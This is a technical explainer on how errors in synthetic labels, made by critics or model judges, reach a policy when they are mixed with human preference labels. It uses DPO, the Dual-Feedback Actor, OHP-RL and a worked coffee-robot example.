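# Mixing synthetic and human preference labels in one policy update: how label errors reach the policy

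## Preference labels, policies and critics

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns from pairs of options, with a label on each pair marking the better one. Developers use it where a good result is easy to recognise but hard to score, such as a helpful answer or a careful movement. The labels originally came from people, but many now come from other models or from formulas, largely because these are cheaper. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of a language model's label at less than a cent. A developer with a few thousand human labels and a cheap source of millions more therefore has a reason to train on both at once.

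A robot arm is carrying a full cup of coffee to a table. At one moment it can either swing straight across (action A) or move slowly and keep the cup level (action B). A person who watches both in simulation labels B as better. A trained network scores A at 8.1 and B at 7.3, so a program that labels pairs by comparing scores labels A as better. If both the human label and the program's synthetic label go into the training data, the first pushes the robot towards the slow movement and the second towards the fast one. The labels alone don't show which is mistaken, and finding out requires knowing what the network's scores represent.

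### Policies, Q-values and critics

The model being trained is the policy. It gives each possible action $a$ a probability in each situation, or state, $s$, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and one possible policy turns the heater on with probability 1 whenever the room is below 70°F. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model in the same terms: the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. A preference pair is then two actions for the same state, with a label marking one as better.

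In reinforcement learning the policy tries actions, collects numerical rewards from a function that its designers wrote, and shifts towards actions that earn more. An action's worth depends on what follows it, and the Q-value captures this. It is the expected total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

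The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot earns 10 points when the cup arrives and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The fast movement delivers the cup two steps later, so its Q-value is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The slow one takes three steps and has a Q-value of about 7.3.

Nobody can compute this expectation exactly for a real robot, because it runs over every way the future might go. A critic is a neural network that learns to estimate it. The training data usually comes from a replay buffer, which stores the states the policy has met, the actions it took and the rewards that followed. *Policy as Data* (2026) describes how three widely used algorithms, DDPG, TD3 and SAC, learn a critic from the buffer and then use the critic to improve the policy. This greatly reduces the amount of new experience needed, but it also means that the critic's mistakes reach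 the policy. The error analysis in *Policy as Data* includes a separate term for "critic-label bias", alongside others for problems such as stale data and thin coverage of the possible states.

### From values to labels: the Bradley-Terry model and DPO

To learn from pairs one needs some link between how good two options are and which of them a labeller will pick. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model. If the options have values $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

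$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal values give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to both values changes nothing. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by imagining a fallible judge who perceives each option's true value plus a random disturbance and picks whichever looks higher. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the logistic formula follows exactly. Under this model, some labels will therefore favor the option with the lower true value, mostly on close calls. The model also assumes that every option has a place on a single scale, which real preferences may not fit. Lambert notes that measured preferences may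 not be transitive: people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the most common way of applying this to a language model, known as DPO. Its starting point is a goal with two parts: earn a high reward, but do not drift far from a frozen copy of the model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This goal has a known best solution, in which each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that everything sums to one. Run backwards, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

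$$r = \beta \log \rho + c$$

Here $\rho$ is the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and $c$ is what the rescaling leaves behind. This awkward term $c$ depends on the prompt $x$ and not on the answer $y$, so it drops out when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that needs no separate reward model. With $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one,

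$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The margin $m$ measures how much further the policy has moved from the reference towards the preferred answer than towards the rejected one.

Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of 0.2, and training has moved the policy to 0.3 for the preferred answer and 0.1 for the rejected one. (Whole answers have far smaller probabilities in practice, but only the ratios affect the loss.) The margin is log 1.5 − log 0.5, or about 1.10. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the loss is −log σ(0.55), or about 0.46. Before training, the margin was zero and the loss was 0.69, so the policy has made progress on this pair. If the label is swapped, the margin becomes −1.10, the loss rises to 1.01, and the next update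 moves the policy back toward the reference.

In this formula, the label only determines which answer is treated as preferred and which as rejected. The formula doesn't account for who or what produced the label, or how sure they were. It therefore treats a pair that a critic scores almost equally the same as one on which every human annotator agrees.

### Where synthetic labels come from

Five sources are in use.

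- A critic can supply them, with the higher Q-value deciding the winner; Khorasani and colleagues do this in their Dual-Feedback Actor, an algorithm that also accepts human labels.
- Monte Carlo rollouts play each option out to the end, usually several times, and compare the total rewards; *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) uses a cheaper relative and compares the returns of episodes already on record.
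- A reward model is a network that learns from earlier human comparisons to score new options, an approach that *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied to short video clips of an agent's behaviour.
- A language-model judge receives both options in a prompt and names the better one, as in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), where the options are stretches of simulated traffic control.
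- The policy can even label its own output, for instance by answering a question many times and counting the most frequent answer as correct, the method under study in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

These are all measurable proxies for what people want, but they differ in how directly they draw on human input. Reward models and language-model judges have at least been trained on human choices or human writing. A critic reflects only the reward function its designers wrote, and a vote over a policy's own answers has no outside check.

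### Random noise and bias

Random label noise is error that does not depend on the content of the pair, while label bias is error that consistently favors certain kinds of answers, such as longer ones.

The rate at which a labeller disagrees with people is not enough to determine whether its errors are harmful. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with one long and one short answer, and people prefer the short answer in 60. A distracted annotator mislabels 20 pairs at random. That flips about 12 of the 60 and 8 of the other 40, so the short answer still wins about 56 times. The labels still favour short answers, though less strongly, and collecting more of them makes that preference clearer. Now suppose a language-model judge also gets 20 pairs wrong, but always by choosing the long answer when people prefer the short one. The short answer then wins only 40 times, so the labels favour long answers,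 and collecting more labels from the same judge would not correct this.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. One answer in each pair was written with access to stored facts about the participant, and the other was written without it. A language-model judge predicted the participants' clear preferences with 59.6% accuracy. The automatic evaluators were biased towards the personalised answer, choosing it substantially more often than the participants did.

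Agreement among models is weak evidence that their labels are unbiased. On 300 pairs, *TaP* (2025) found that language-model annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. Low noise would produce such agreement, but so could a bias shared by models with similar training. The models also matched the human annotators at around 80% or better, so any shared bias was probably modest on those pairs. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias.

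Human preference labels can also be biased. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the human annotator favoured clips in which the game-playing agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The reward learned from those labels contained "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

Many label errors are neither purely noise nor purely bias, because they are more common when the two answers are close in quality. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) simulates two such kinds of error alongside purely random flips. One makes a wrong label more likely as the gap in quality shrinks, as the Bradley-Terry model does. The other adds a random error to each answer's score before comparing the scores. Neither favours any feature of the answers,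 so both are much closer to noise than to bias here.

### How far people agree

A single human preference label is too noisy to treat as the truth. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts picked the same report 71.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher in law than in the arts. The team deliberately made the pairs hard by keeping only the two best reports for each question, so agreement should be higher on easier material.

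The rate at which two experts disagree overstates how often each is wrong. If they err independently, and equally often on every pair, 71.4% agreement means each errs on about 17% of pairs and a majority vote of three errs on about 8%. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on their labels, which looks too pessimistic because their final labels are majority votes. The independence assumption is optimistic, though, because some pairs are hard for everyone and some may have no right answer.

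People are not always consistent in their own preferences. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% for preferences they had first called "much better" and 59% for "slightly better". *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) also suggests that labels are less reliable when two answers are close. Its five annotators could declare a tie, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. Basic DPO does not allow ties, so it trains on a near-tie as a full-strength preference for one answer.

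### Two gaps

The coffee example has two possible explanations. In one, the designers did think of spills and wrote a 10-point penalty into the reward. If the fast movement spills half the time on arrival, its true Q-value is about 4, and the critic's estimate of 8.1 is wrong. More data or a better training method could fix that. In the other, the designers rewarded delivery and forgot about spills. Then 8.1 and 7.3 are exactly right, and the fast movement does earn more reward, even though the person wants the coffee to stay in the cup.

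The critic's estimate can differ from the reward as specified, which can itself differ from what people want. A perfect critic removes only the first difference. It would still rate the fast movement higher as long as the reward ignored spills. Improving a critic can even increase its disagreement with people. An inaccurate critic that undervalued the fast movement at 7.0 would have matched the person's preference by accident, and further training would have corrected that error, making the critic disagree with the person.

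Many experiments measure success by the specified reward, which makes it easy to miss the gap between that reward and what people want. In the 2018 Atari study, synthetic labels produced better results than human ones, but the game's score was used both to generate the synthetic labels and to measure the results. That is a fair test when the score is the goal. It cannot show that labels from a reward function would beat human labels in a kitchen, where the person's objection to the fast movement may be the only sign that the reward function left something out.

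## How one update takes in human and critic-made labels

The Dual-Feedback Actor (DFA) puts human labels and critic-made labels through the same training step. Khorasani and colleagues designed it for tasks like the coffee robot's, where a numerical reward exists and people may also be willing to compare actions. For a state $s$, a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\alpha m), \qquad m = \log \pi(a^+ \mid s) - \log \pi(a^- \mid s)$$

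This is DPO's loss without the reference policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ replaces DPO's $\beta$, but nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to where it started. Training on human labels uses only this loss. Annotators can also compare whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions), in which case the loss sums the log-probabilities of the individual actions.

### How the critic labels a pair

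When numerical rewards are available, DFA makes its own pairs out of the replay buffer:

1. Pick a stored state $s$, along with the action $a$ that the policy took there.
2. Find the other stored state closest to $s$ (by ordinary Euclidean distance) and take the action $a'$ stored with it.
3. Compute the critic's estimates $Q(s,a)$ and $Q(s,a')$.
4. Label the action with the higher estimate as preferred, and apply the loss above.

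Both estimates are for $s$, even though the policy took $a'$ in a different state. For example, the coffee robot's buffer might hold one moment when it swung fast and a nearly identical moment from another run when it moved slowly. The critic scores both movements for the first moment, giving the fast one 8.1 and the slow one 7.3, so the fast one becomes the preferred action. The robot may never have moved slowly from exactly that position, so the 7.3 may be partly a guess.

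A critic-made label records only which of the two Q-values is higher. In the paper's diagram of the algorithm, human and synthetic pairs both feed into one policy update, and the paper gives no rule for weighting them. (The printed loss for synthetic pairs omits $\alpha$, probably by mistake, since the surrounding text includes it.) In the experiments, DFA made 256 new synthetic pairs at every gradient step, a rate that no group of annotators could match.

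### What the theorem guarantees

Khorasani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this loss leads to the same policy as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from numerical rewards. SAC trains a policy to maximize reward plus $\lambda$ times its entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are. Entropy is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and largest for one that picks all actions equally often. The soft-optimal Q-function, $Q^*$, gives the expected sum of future reward and entropy bonuses from taking an action and then following the best policy for this combined goal.

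Their Theorem 5.2 assumes that labels are random and follow the Bradley-Terry model on $Q^*$:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid s) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)]\big)$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how consistently the labeller favours the better action. (The paper's own symbol is $\beta$, which would clash with DPO's.) The theorem also assumes that every pair of actions comes up equally often and that the policy is a table, with a separately adjustable probability for each action in each state. The loss then has exactly one minimum:

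$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\kappa}{\alpha}\, Q^*(s,a)\right)$$

This is also SAC's ideal policy when $\lambda = \alpha/\kappa$.

The policy implies a preference probability, $\sigma(\alpha m)$, and the loss is lowest when that probability matches the share of labels favouring each action. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, the two match only if $\alpha m$ equals $\kappa$ times the gap in value. Suppose the true soft values are 8.1 and 7.3 and $\kappa$ is 1. The gap of 0.8 means that 69% of labels favour the fast movement. If the policy has only those two options, training with $\alpha$ at 1 makes it move fast 69% of the time too. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the value DFA used in four of its six control tasks, the margin must be 4 and the policy moves fast 98% of the time.

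The published proof has a gap. It goes from a condition on sums over all actions to a condition on each pair by dropping terms that may not cancel when there are three or more actions. The theorem still holds because the policy above satisfies the condition on sums, and the loss is strictly convex, so there is only one solution.

A real algorithm has to use a critic that is still learning in place of $Q^*$, a case covered by Remark 5.3 in the paper. If the labels follow Bradley-Terry on the critic's current estimates $Q_k$, the best policy is proportional to $\exp(\kappa Q_k/\alpha)$, which is the same policy that SAC would target at that point in training. As the critic approaches $Q^*$, the policy approaches the soft-optimal one. But this also means that the preference loss doesn't filter out the critic's mistakes. If spills bring the fast movement's true value down to 4 and the critic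 still estimates it at 8.1, the policy will favour the fast movement as strongly as if 8.1 were correct.

The assumption is a strong one for human labels because it requires people's preferences to follow the same $Q^*$, which comes from the reward the designers wrote. If the designers forgot about spills, a person who prefers the slow movement violates the assumption, however careful and consistent they are. The theorem therefore applies only when human and synthetic labels agree about what is valuable, but the main reason to worry about mixing them is that they may conflict.

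### Hard labels in place of random ones

The theorem requires labels drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, but DFA always labels the action with the higher critic Q-value as preferred. With $\kappa$ at 1, random labels would favour the higher-valued action about 52% of the time for a Q-gap of 0.1 and about 95% of the time for a gap of 3. DFA favours it every time in both cases, even though a small error in the critic would be enough to reverse the label when the gap is 0.1.

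The choice between Bradley-Terry and hard labels can decide which movement the policy favors when human and synthetic labels are mixed. Suppose 90% of people prefer the slow movement, the critic still estimates 8.1 for the fast movement and 7.3 for the slow one, and the training data holds equal numbers of human and synthetic labels for this pair. If the synthetic labels follow Bradley-Terry, the fast movement wins 10% of the human labels and 69% of the synthetic ones, or about 40% overall. With $\alpha$ at 1, the policy that fits these labels best moves slowly 60% of the time. With hard labels and everything else unchanged, the fast movement wins 10% of the human labels and 100% of the synthetic ones, or 55% overall, and the best-fitting policy moves fast 55% of the time.

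Hard labels also leave the loss without a minimum if the critic is the only labeller and the fast movement wins every time. Matching those labels requires $\sigma(\alpha m) = 1$, which takes an infinite margin, so the loss keeps falling as the probability of the slow movement shrinks towards zero.

A reference policy does not solve this. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) analyses DPO when one answer always beats another. Bradley-Terry then requires an infinite difference in value, and the best policy gives the losing answer zero probability, however strong the penalty for moving away from the reference. Small samples can produce the same result by chance. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three of them will all choose it about half the time, and the data will look as though everyone prefers it. The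 paper proposes replacing the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a finite target margin. That would keep the margin from growing without limit, though a Q-gap of 0.1 would still get the same label as a gap of 3.

With more than two actions, whether a finite best fit exists depends on a condition that Ford proved in 1957 and that Han, Luo and Xu (2026) use as their starting point in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. If each label is drawn as an arrow from the loser to the winner, a finite best fit exists only if the arrows lead from every action to every other action. When all the labels come from one fixed set of Q-values, every arrow points up the critic's ranking, so no path leads back down. A fixed batch of such labels therefore never has a finite best fit for a policy stored as a table.

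A human label that contradicts the critic pushes $m$ down. If nine synthetic labels favour the fast movement and one human label favours the slow one, the best-fitting $m$ for that pair is finite, with $\sigma(\alpha m)$ at 0.9. The policy still favours the fast movement, but the human label stops it from ruling out the slow one altogether.

In practice, the policy has limited time to become extremely certain of the critic's rankings, because the critic changes during training and some of those rankings reverse. The loss also pushes the policy less as the margin grows, and the policy is a neural network that cannot set each probability separately. DFA's listed settings include an entropy temperature, so the code may contain an entropy term that the printed preference loss lacks. The result for fixed labels is best read as a tendency, in which the loss keeps rewarding greater certainty about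 the critic's ranking of two actions as long as that ranking does not change.

### Putting the probabilities back

There are two simple ways to bring the algorithm closer to the theorem. One is to draw each label at random, with the higher action winning with probability $p = \sigma(\kappa \times \text{gap})$, and to draw it afresh each time the pair comes up. The other is a soft label, which uses both orders at once and weights them by their probabilities:

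$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(\alpha m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\alpha m)$$

On average, a soft label and a label drawn at random from it give the same gradient. But if the label is drawn once and then kept, the policy can learn the random result of that draw. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) measured this effect in image classification, where annotators often disagree and the model should reproduce the spread of their answers. When labels were redrawn on every pass through the data, the error in the predicted spread was 0.503, about the same as the 0.510 with soft labels. Keeping each draw for 5, 10 or 50 passes raised the error to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669.

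DFA makes new pairs at every step, but whenever the same two actions come up in the same state, they get the same label until the critic reverses their order.

Calculating $p$ is easier with a critic than with many other labellers, because the critic already provides the necessary gap, which DFA discards. Language-model judges take a little more work. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three options: query the judge several times and average the verdicts, ask it for a numerical score, or read off the probabilities it assigns to each possible verdict. For human labels, Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, show each pair of trajectories to several people and convert the share of votes into an estimated difference in value. They first trim shares close to 0 or 1, because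 a unanimous vote would otherwise imply an infinite difference.

Probabilistic labels require the designer to choose $\kappa$. Q-values scale with the reward, so multiplying every reward by ten turns a gap of 0.8 into a gap of 8 and raises $p$ from 69% to 99.97%, unless the designer lowers $\kappa$ to compensate. For a given $\kappa$, $p$ also depends only on the gap between the two estimates, not on how reliable they are, so a critic that mistakenly scores the worse option far higher still produces a nearly certain wrong label.

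### Experiments with one kind of label at a time

Khorasani and colleagues first compared DFA with SAC on six simulated control tasks, including a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. Each algorithm ran for 10 million steps with five random seeds, and all of DFA's labels came from its critic. DFA matched or exceeded SAC on all six tasks. On one, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the team found no settings with which SAC learned at all. Others had reported the same problem. The search for nearest states made DFA somewhat slower. It took 8 hours on the pendulum task, compared with 6.5 for SAC, and 9 hours on the swimmer, compared with 8.

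DFA's learning curves were also noticeably smoother. The paper suggests that the synthetic pairs remove noise, but no experiment isolates the cause. Hard labels may be part of the reason. A hard label depends only on which Q-value is higher, so it stays the same when the critic's estimates rise and fall together. SAC trains its policy on the estimates themselves, so those shifts affect it more. If hard labels do help, switching to probabilistic labels could make training less stable, but nobody has compared the two on these tasks.

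These results show that hard critic-made labels can train a good policy in simulation. The paper also treats them as confirmation of Theorem 5.2 and concludes that numerical rewards can be dropped once the preference data matches the optimal Q-values. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it used hard labels where the theorem requires random ones, and its critic learned from numerical rewards throughout. The comparison was also fairly small, with 64 units per network layer and a buffer of 20,000 transitions, or 0.2% of each run's experience.

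The second experiment used only simulated human labels, in a grid of 5 by 5 cells. Each cell had a 0.5 probability of holding a reward, which could be positive or negative. The agent started in the centre and had 20 steps to collect as much reward as it could, but each move had a 0.4 probability of going in the opposite direction to the one chosen. Simulated annotators chose between pairs of trajectories, with probabilities given by a Bradley-Terry model of their total rewards, and the majority choice became the label.

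In the main run, 500 annotators voted on each pair, which removes nearly all the randomness from the labels. If two trajectories differ by 0.5 in total reward, a single annotator picks the better one 62% of the time, and a majority of 500 picks it almost always. Even at a difference of 0.1, where a single annotator is right 52% of the time, the majority is right about 87% of the time. Taking the majority also discards the vote shares, which Zhang and Ying's method uses.

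DFA learned faster than a two-stage method that first fits a reward model to the labels and then trains on it, even when the reward model got 400,000 steps of data instead of 200,000. DFA performed almost as well as an algorithm with access to the true rewards. It also beat Zhang and Ying's method, but that comparison is weak because the original code was unavailable, so the team had to rebuild the method and struggled to tune it. The paper reports the same pattern in the appendix for a 10 by 10 grid with 500 votes and a 20 by 20 grid with either 100 votes or one. The single-vote run is the most informative because only its labels keep their Bradley-Terry randomness.

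On the grid, DFA hardly learned with $\alpha$ at 1, did better between 0.2 and 0.6, did best at 0.001 and got worse again at $10^{-8}$. The paper attributes the last result to an overly random policy. The gradient is proportional to $\alpha$, so at $10^{-8}$ the policy may barely have moved from its random starting point. This could explain why it was so random even though, according to the theorem, the policy should become more decisive as $\alpha$ shrinks.

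No run in the main text or the appendix mixes human and synthetic labels. The control tasks used only critic labels, and the grids used only labels from simulated annotators. Even a mixed run on these grids would have been an easy case, because the simulated annotators judge by the same reward that a critic would learn from. The two sets of labels could differ because of noise or critic error, but not because the reward left something out.

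Khorasani and colleagues list "the noise inherited by synthetic preferences from early Q estimates" among the main limitations. They add in their appendix that DFA may reinforce unsafe behaviour faster than training on rewards alone if early Q-values or human labels favour it. They do not measure either effect.

### Keeping human preferences out of the critic's labels

The robot-learning method *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both human preferences and a critic, but the critic does not label anything. A person watched a real robot arm during training and took over with a hand controller when a movement looked wrong. Each takeover yields a preference pair in which the person's action, $a_p$, is preferred and the action the policy had proposed at that moment, $a_w$, is rejected.

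The critic learns only from actions the robot actually carried out, including the human ones, and the policy learns from the critic in the usual SAC way. Human preferences enter through a separate term in the policy's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = g(s)\,\big(\lVert \tilde{a} - a_p\rVert - \lVert \tilde{a} - a_w\rVert\big)$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the policy's current action, and the double bars denote distance between actions. The term pulls the policy towards what the person did and away from what the person rejected. Unlike the logistic loss with hard labels, it has a minimum. The difference in brackets can't go below minus the distance between $a_p$ and $a_w$, and it reaches that value when the policy copies the human action.

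The factor $g(s)$ is a gate, a small learned function between 0 and 1 that sets how much the preference counts in each state. Training moves the gate towards $\sigma(Q(s,a_p) - Q(s,\tilde a))$ in states where the person took over, and towards zero in states where the robot acted on its own. The critic's scores, $Q$, therefore affect how much each human preference counts. In the coffee robot example, the slow human movement scores 7.3 and the policy's fast one 8.1, so the gate's target is $\sigma(-0.8)$, or 0.31. With the same scores, DFA's critic would produce an opposing label at full strength, whereas OHP-RL's critic can reduce the weight of the human preference but can't reverse it.

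The separation is only partial, because the critic still pushes the policy, through the ordinary SAC term, towards the fast movement. Mo and colleagues saw this kind of conflict in a task where the arm had to press a bell from above. The reward was 1 for a successful press and 0 otherwise. Policies trained without the preference term rushed to make contact and often moved sideways near the bell. The reward did not account for sideways movement, much as the coffee robot's reward may not account for spills.

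They compared OHP-RL with five other ways of using human takeovers. These are the success rates without human help after training:

| Method | How it uses takeovers | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | Gated preference term in the policy's loss | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SILRI | Imitation term in the policy's loss | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| PVP* | Comparisons that train the critic | 100% | 32% | 34% |
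| HIL-SERL | Extra data for the critic | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| HG-DAgger | Imitation only, no reward | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | Comparisons that train the critic, no reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |

Every figure is an even number, which suggests 50 trials per task. If so, OHP-RL leads SILRI by a single trial on the sandbag. Its lead on the ball is 12 trials, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Mo and colleagues modified PVP to suit their rewards, so the PVP* scores may not reflect the original method.

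In a further test on the sandbag, the human corrections were cruder, with the person steering the arm away from danger but not back to a good path. SILRI fell from 66% to 30% and OHP-RL from 68% to 52%. This makes sense if a crude correction is a poor example to copy but still better than the action it replaced.

The method still needed the reward. On the bell task, training on preferences without the SAC term gave only 34% success. Most of the gate's benefit to success seems to come from letting its value fall in states where the robot needs no help. Fixing the gate at 0.5 everywhere gave 76% success, against 100% for the full method. But a gate trained towards a constant 0.5 in takeover states, with no input from the critic, also reached 100%, though the robot took longer to complete the task (3.0 seconds against 2.4). The critic's contribution may be small because its range is narrow.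 With rewards of 0 and 1, and ignoring entropy bonuses, Q-values lie between 0 and 1, so the gate's target in takeover states can only vary between about 0.27 and 0.73.

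## When a critic ranks two actions wrongly

A critic's estimates for two actions can be far off and still give the correct label, because the label depends only on which estimate is higher. Suppose the coffee robot's reward ignores spills, so the true Q-values are 8.1 for the fast movement and 7.3 for the slow one. A critic that adds 50 to both gives 58.1 and 57.3, so it still labels the fast movement as better. A much more accurate critic, which is exact for the fast movement and only 1 too high for the slow one, gives 8.1 and 8.3 and labels the pair wrongly.

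What matters is the error in the difference between the two estimates. An error that both actions share cancels out, and an error specific to one action does not. ("Wrong" here means that a label contradicts the true Q-values under the designers' reward, whatever people prefer.)

### How often a label flips

Let $g$ be the true gap in value between the better and the worse action. Suppose the critic estimates this gap as $g + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation $t$. The label is wrong when $\varepsilon$ falls below $-g$, so

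$$P(\text{wrong label}) = \Phi(-g/t)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For the coffee robot $g$ is 0.8. If $t$ is 0.4, about 2% of labels for such pairs are wrong. If $t$ is 0.8 the figure is 16%, and if $t$ is 4 it is 42%, not much better than tossing a coin.

The error in the estimated gap between two actions has standard deviation $t$, which depends on how much error the two estimates share. If each estimate's error has standard deviation $s$ and the two errors have correlation $\rho$, then $t = s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. A critic with $s = 5$ and uncorrelated errors has a $t$ of about 7.1 and mislabels 45% of pairs with a gap of 0.8. A critic with the same $s$ and a correlation of 0.99 has a $t$ of about 0.7 and mislabels 13% of those pairs. Checking each estimate separately against the truth would show the two critics to be equally accurate.

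Not every wrong label is equally costly. If the policy acts on a wrong label, it gives up $g$, so the expected loss per label is $g\,\Phi(-g/t)$:

| True gap | Wrong labels | Expected loss per label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1t | 46% | 0.05t |
| 0.5t | 31% | 0.15t |
| 0.75t | 23% | 0.17t |
| 1t | 16% | 0.16t |
| 2t | 2.3% | 0.05t |
| 3t | 0.1% | 0.004t |

The loss peaks where $\Phi(-u) = u\,\varphi(u)$, with $u = g/t$ and $\varphi$ the standard normal density. This gives a gap of about $0.75t$ and a loss of about $0.17t$. The critic most often misranks near-ties, where choosing the wrong action does little harm, and rarely misranks actions separated by a large gap, where the harm would be greater. A moderately noisy critic can therefore mislabel many pairs without doing much damage per decision, though the losses add up over the many decisions a robot makes in an episode.

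This result depends on the error having a mean of zero. A critic that consistently undervalues the better action by an amount $b$, relative to the worse one, has a form of label bias, and the probability of a wrong label becomes $\Phi((b-g)/t)$. Once $b$ exceeds $g$, most labels are wrong, and the expected loss is no longer capped at $0.17t$. When $b$ is 3 and $t$ is 0.5, the critic mislabels about 98% of pairs with a gap of 2.

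### Where the errors come from

Early in training, a critic's estimates come from random initial weights, so its labels are close to coin tosses. It usually improves by temporal-difference learning, which moves its estimate for an action towards the reward that followed plus its own estimate for the next state. Information about a distant reward travels backwards through these updates. The coffee robot's critic must first learn that the last movement before delivery is valuable, then the movement before that, and so on. Until this information reaches the moment where the robot chooses between moving fast and moving slowly, the critic's label for that choice is based on little information about either action.

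*RankQ* (2026) tracked how often critics scored successful actions above four kinds of worse ones in a simulated cube-stacking task. The SAC variant that used only temporal-difference learning had the lowest accuracy and improved most slowly. CQL and Cal-QL ranked successful actions well above random or very noisy ones but did less well against mildly noisy ones. The flip formula predicts this difference if a mildly noisy action is nearly as good as the original. The method under study, which explicitly trains the critic to rank actions, was the most accurate in all four categories.

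DFA relabels its pairs at every step, so when the critic improves, its earlier mistakes drop out of the labels. An algorithm that stores labels would keep those mistakes for longer. The algorithm in *Policy as Data* stores the critic's estimate of each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state. It then trains the policy on a weighted average of past estimates. Averaging should remove some random error, but old estimates may describe an earlier version of the policy.

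Many critics estimate future value from the highest-scoring action in the next state, which tends to overestimate it. Suppose that state has five actions, all worth exactly 10, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the five estimates will be about 11.2 on average, and the critic's updates pass the excess back to earlier states. Thrun and Schwartz described this problem in 1993. In 2010 van Hasselt proposed keeping two estimates, one to choose the action and the other to score it, so that an overestimate in one does not inflate the result. Fujimoto and colleagues showed in 2018 that overestimation also affects algorithms with continuous actions, where the policy moves towards actions the critic overestimates.

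Their algorithm, TD3, uses twin critics and takes the lower of the two estimates. SAC does the same when it calculates the value of the next state, as *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Taking the lower estimate can overcorrect. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the estimates of critics trained for a million steps with the returns their policies earned in simulated control tasks. Four of the average errors for SAC were −55, −14, 2 and −14 points of return. These figures alone don't show whether the labels are wrong, because a critic that undervalues every action in a state by 55 points still ranks them correctly.

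However, taking the lower estimate can turn random error into a bias against unfamiliar actions. Suppose the coffee robot has nearly always moved slowly, so the twin critics' errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for the slow movement and 2 for the fast one. The lower of two independent estimates is, on average, about 0.56 standard deviations below the true value. The lower estimate therefore averages about 7.2 for the slow movement and 7.0 for the fast one, even though the fast one is better. Labels based on the lower of two estimates would be wrong about 54% of the time, compared with about 35% for a single critic with these errors. Real twin critics learn from the same data and share some of their errors, which weakens the effect.

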